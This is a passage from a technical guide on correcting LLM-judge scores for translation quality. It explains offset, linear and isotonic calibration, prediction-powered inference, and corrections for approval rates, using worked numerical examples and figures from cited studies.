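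None of this shows how well the judge works on new source texts. When the demonstrations came from another source text, its average F1 on WMT23 fell below that of xCOMET. A developer who keeps adjusting a translation system to raise this judge's scores may improve the system's output only on the fixed texts, and the scores would not show that the improvement is limited to them.

The method could help if the client had the same product pages retranslated with every new system, but it is no use for the team's 10,000 new segments. Three rated translations per source were enough to beat xCOMET, and the team has one for each of its 400 segments. Rating two more for each segment, 800 in total, would cost about $3,900.

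## Correcting the scores that the final prompt gives

In the earlier example, the harsh judge ranked the four translations in nearly the same order as the experts did but scored most of them too low. Telling the judge to be more lenient might fix this, but it might also change which errors the judge reports. Once the prompt is final, the team can instead adjust the scores by arithmetic. To fit the adjustment, the team needs expert ratings that had no influence on the prompt.

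### Offset, linear fit and isotonic regression

Suppose experts have rated 100 such segments, and the judge gave them only five different scores. The figures are invented.

| Judge's score | Segments | Experts' average | After offset | After linear fit | After isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | −0.5 | 1.0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| −1 | 20 | −1.0 | 0.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| −5 | 20 | −3.2 | −4.0 | −2.8 | −3.0 |
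| −6 | 10 | −2.6 | −5.0 | −3.2 | −3.0 |
| −10 | 10 | −5.0 | −9.0 | −5.0 | −5.0 |

A constant offset adds the average difference between the expert and judge scores to every judge score. The judge averages −2.8 here and the experts −1.8, so the offset is 1.0. This correction needs the least data. If the differences have a standard deviation of 3, the offset has a standard error of 0.42 with 50 segments and 0.21 with 200. But it fits these scores badly, because it raises a flawless translation from 0 to +1, which the scale doesn't allow, and still leaves the worst translations four points too low.

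A linear fit also stretches or shrinks the scale:

adjusted score = a + b × judge's score, where b = r × (spread of experts' scores / spread of judge's scores)

In the table, a is −0.54 and b is 0.45. The sample must include bad translations as well as good ones, or the estimate of the slope will be very unreliable. The slope also depends on the correlation r. If r is 0.25 and both sets of scores have the same spread, two translations that the judge scored ten points apart are 2.5 points apart after the correction. This lowers the average error, but nearly every translation may then score above a fixed pass mark.

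Isotonic regression fits a curve that can take any shape as long as it never reverses the judge's order. It averages the experts' scores at each judge score, then merges neighbouring groups whose averages are in the wrong order. Here the experts rated the −6 group higher than the −5 group, so both get their combined average of −3.0. According to *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025), the corrected scores have exactly the same average as the experts' scores on the fitted sample. Isotonic regression needs more data than fitting a line because each step of the curve depends on its own segments, and the lowest step here has only ten.

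*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) uses isotonic regression in a medical setting, with 300 expert-panel scores. The LLM judges were too strict, and the correction removed the average difference between their scores and the experts'. It also moved the scores closer together, because it raised them all while the maximum stayed at 5. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) fits a separate curve for each judge on each dataset. A translation team with enough ratings could likewise fit one for each language pair.

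*Quantiles, Not Points* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) compared 17 methods for adjusting judge scores on English texts, such as summaries and chatbot answers, that people had rated from 1 to 5. The main judge models were GPT-5, Kimi K3, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B. Quantile matching, which replaces each judge score with the human score of the same rank, worked best overall. It cut the median absolute error by 31%, to 0.53 points. The median rank correlation with the human ratings was 0.494 both before and after adjustment.

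For methods that learn from one rating at a time or in small batches, stopping after 200 ratings typically left the error 5% to 6% above its lowest value, and stopping after 100 left it about 9% above. Translation scores may need more data, because MQM has many more possible values than a five-point scale. Adjustment also brought GPT-OSS-20B's average error to within 0.023 points of GPT-5's, so a cheap judge may be enough if the only problem is the size of its scores.

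### Wrong rankings and wrong explanations

An adjustment of this kind uses only the score. If the judge gives 0 both to a perfect translation and to one whose reversed meaning it missed, the two still have the same score afterwards. If it scores the worse of two translations higher, isotonic regression can at best turn the wrong order into a tie. The adjustment also doesn't help the team decide which translations to publish. In the table, the team would approve the same segments with a pass mark of −2 on the isotonic scores as with a pass mark of −1 on the original ones.

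The adjustment can change the order only if it uses information besides the score. *Causal Judge Evaluation* includes answer length, because LLM judges often favour long answers, and this improved the ranking. A translation team could try the same with segment length.

Correcting the scores doesn't change the judge's explanations. If the judge marks the correct word *verpflanzt* as a major error, the linear fit changes the score from −5 to −2.8, but the explanation still calls the word a major error. The listed penalties also no longer add up to the adjusted score, so the team should show editors the original score next to it.

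### Prediction-powered inference

Often the team wants the average quality of a large batch rather than a score for each segment. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines many judge scores with a few expert ones:

estimate = judge's average on all segments + average of (expert − judge) on the expert-rated segments

Suppose the judge averages −3.5 over 10,000 segments. Experts rate 200 held-out segments, drawn at random from the same texts, and score them 1.2 points higher than the judge on average. The estimate is −3.5 + 1.2 = −2.3. If the judge's scores have a standard deviation of 5 and the differences one of 3, the standard error is

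√(5²/10,000 + 3²/200) = √0.0475 ≈ 0.22

If the experts' scores also have a standard deviation of 5, their 200 ratings alone would give a standard error of 5/√200 ≈ 0.35. To reach 0.22 without the judge, the team would need about 526 expert ratings, which would cost roughly $1,600 more at the rates Popov and colleagues estimated.

The correction's accuracy depends on drawing the segments at random. If the experts rate only shop messages, the correction may be wrong for manuals. If they rate 20 whole documents of ten segments each, and differences within a document have a correlation of 0.1, the standard error rises to about 0.30.

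The example is also optimistic about the judge. These standard deviations imply a correlation of 0.82 between the judge's scores and the experts', while the highest in the Smartling study was 0.25. At 0.25, the differences would have a standard deviation of 6.1 and the standard error would be 0.44, worse than ignoring the judge. The usual remedy is to give the judge's scores a weight, λ:

estimate = experts' average + λ × (judge's average on all segments − judge's average on the expert-rated segments)

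With λ = 1 this is the earlier formula, and with λ = 0 it uses only the expert ratings. When the judge has scored far more segments than the experts have, the best λ is close to the slope b of the linear fit, and the share of expert ratings saved is about r², where r is the correlation. This share is about 67% at a correlation of 0.82 and 6% at 0.25.

### If the ratings had already shaped the prompt

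Now suppose the 200 segments were the team's tuning set. After many revisions of the prompt, the judge scores them only 0.2 points below the experts on average, and the differences have a standard deviation of 1.5. On new segments, the average gap is still 1.2 points and the standard deviation is still 3. The estimate becomes −3.5 + 0.2 = −3.3, with a standard error of 0.12. The 95% interval runs from −3.5 to −3.1, which is far from the correct value of −2.3 and narrower than the interval from segments not used for tuning.

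The error equals the part of the improvement that didn't carry over, so it would be small for a prompt that had barely overfitted. The team can't know whether it is small without fresh ratings. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) recommends re-estimating the results on held-out data if anyone tuned the judge's configuration.

After the final test, the sealed test set can be used to estimate the correction, provided its documents are representative of the texts to be rated. Cross-validation over those documents then shows how accurate the corrected scores are.

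### How many expert ratings translation metrics save

*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, August 2026) tested prediction-powered inference on six WMT datasets. Each had 1,098 to 1,955 source texts, 11 to 17 translation systems and 25 to 35 automatic metrics. The task was to estimate how much better one system is than another. For each pair of systems, the saving in human annotation is the squared correlation between the human and the automatic score differences. The table gives the average saving over all pairs, in percent.

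| Test data | Best metric | Its saving | GEMBA | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German, 2022 | MetricX | 15.5 | – | 1.3 |
| English to Russian, 2022 | MetricX | 13.5 | – | 1.4 |
| Chinese to English, 2022 | COMET-22 | 9.3 | – | 0.5 |
| English to Chinese, 2023 | CometKiwi | 18.6 | 9.0 | 0.3 |
| Japanese to English, 2023 | CometKiwi-XXL | 10.1 | 6.2 | 1.6 |
| Czech to Ukrainian, 2024 | MetricX-24 | 12.4 | 6.9 | 4.3 |

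The best metrics were all trained. GEMBA, the only LLM judge in the table, saved between 6% and 9%. The 2023 figures are for GEMBA-MQM, which used GPT-4, and the 2024 figure is for GEMBA-ESA. For Japanese to English, GEMBA-MQM came third of 35 by soft pairwise accuracy but sixteenth by saving, which depends on agreement on individual segments.

These savings are for comparing two systems. For estimating the average quality of one system, the savings are probably about 11% to 20%, based on the squares of GEMBA's correlations with the human scores within each system. Newer judges may do better, but noise in the human ratings limits the savings. Where two experts' ratings correlate at 0.50, even a perfect judge would correlate at only 0.71 with one expert's ratings, which would save half of the ratings.

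The study gives stronger evidence that the judge's scores should be corrected than that doing so greatly reduces the number of human scores needed. Gao and colleagues repeatedly drew 20 to 200 segments with human scores and 800 without. The 95% intervals based on GEMBA's scores alone contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. Corrected intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were narrower than those based on human scores alone.

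Very small samples are still risky. In simulations with 20 human ratings, the standard significance test showed a false difference in up to 12.3% of cases instead of the intended 5%. A permutation test, which randomly flips the signs of the differences, stayed near 5%. The study does not account for disagreement between raters.

### Correcting yes-or-no verdicts

A client may care more about the share of translations without errors than about the average score. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct that share using the judge's sensitivity (here, the share of error-free segments it approves) and specificity (the share of flawed segments it rejects):

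true share = (share approved + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose experts rate 200 random segments and find 100 error-free and 100 flawed. The judge approves 90 of the error-free ones and rejects 70 of the flawed ones, so its sensitivity is 0.9 and its specificity is 0.7. If it approves 60% of the 10,000 segments, the corrected share of error-free segments is (0.6 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 50%.

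The standard error must include the uncertainty in both rates. With p for the share approved, θ for the corrected share, q₁ for sensitivity, q₀ for specificity, N for the number of judged segments, and m₁ and m₀ for the numbers of error-free and flawed segments that the experts rated, it is

√[p(1 − p)/N + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

In this example, this correction gives 50%, plus or minus about 9 percentage points. The 200 expert verdicts alone would give plus or minus 7, and prediction-powered inference with the best weight about 5.5, so correcting the judge this way is worse here than ignoring it. When sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% before the method can beat the same number of human verdicts alone. Lee and colleagues tested seven judge models on comparisons of chatbot answers, and none was accurate enough, though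 Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

The method is more useful when the old expert ratings come from a batch of different quality. Suppose the judge approves 84% of next month's translations and the formula corrects this to 90%. Prediction-powered inference with λ = 1 would subtract the ten-point difference found in the old batch and give 74%. The 90% is right only if the judge's sensitivity and specificity haven't changed. If the new texts contain subtler errors, the judge will probably miss more of them, and the team will need new expert ratings.

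### Correction or further tuning

Suppose the team can afford 200 new expert ratings, at about $980. If it wants an average, tuning has to earn back the ratings it uses. Ye, Zhao and Wang (2025), in *Fine-Tune, Then Rectify*, study this choice for models that predict human ratings. With s of n ratings spent on tuning, and many more segments for the judge to score, the variance of the corrected average is about

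(variance of expert − judge after tuning) / (n − s)

Using 100 of the 200 ratings for tuning is therefore worthwhile only if it halves the variance of the differences, cutting their standard deviation from 3 to about 2.1. Removing constant harshness through tuning doesn't help, because the correction removes it anyway.

The general formality rule for the online shop does better. If formality errors are as common in the new texts as in the tuning set, and unrelated to the judge's other mistakes, the rule lowers the variance from 9 to about 7.6. That would offset the loss of up to 31 of the 200 ratings. A few expert comments might be enough to find such a rule, but after several rounds of revision there may be no rules this useful left to find.

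Ye and colleagues also prove that tuning a model and then correcting its scores beats using the expert ratings alone if the tuned model explains a larger share of the variance in human scores than the share of ratings used for tuning. On wine reviews, their combined method needed 48% to 54% fewer human ratings than a plain average to reach the same accuracy. But they tuned the model's weights rather than its prompt, and with very small samples, prompting the model and then correcting its scores worked better.

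To estimate an average score or the share of error-free translations, the team should therefore use most or all of the new ratings for correction. It can also direct them to the texts where the judge's errors vary most. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) derives a rule of this kind for survey questions. Applied to translation, the rule means that if a batch contains equal numbers of contract segments and shop messages, and the judge's errors have a standard deviation of 6 for contracts and 2 for shop messages, experts should rate three contract segments for every shop message. The team then corrects each type separately and combines the results, weighting each type by its share of the batch.

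If editors will act on individual scores and error marks, the money is better spent on more tuning, because correcting the scores can't find an omission that the judge missed or remove an error that it marked wrongly. The team should still keep some of the new ratings to refit the correction, because any change to the prompt can alter how harshly the judge scores.
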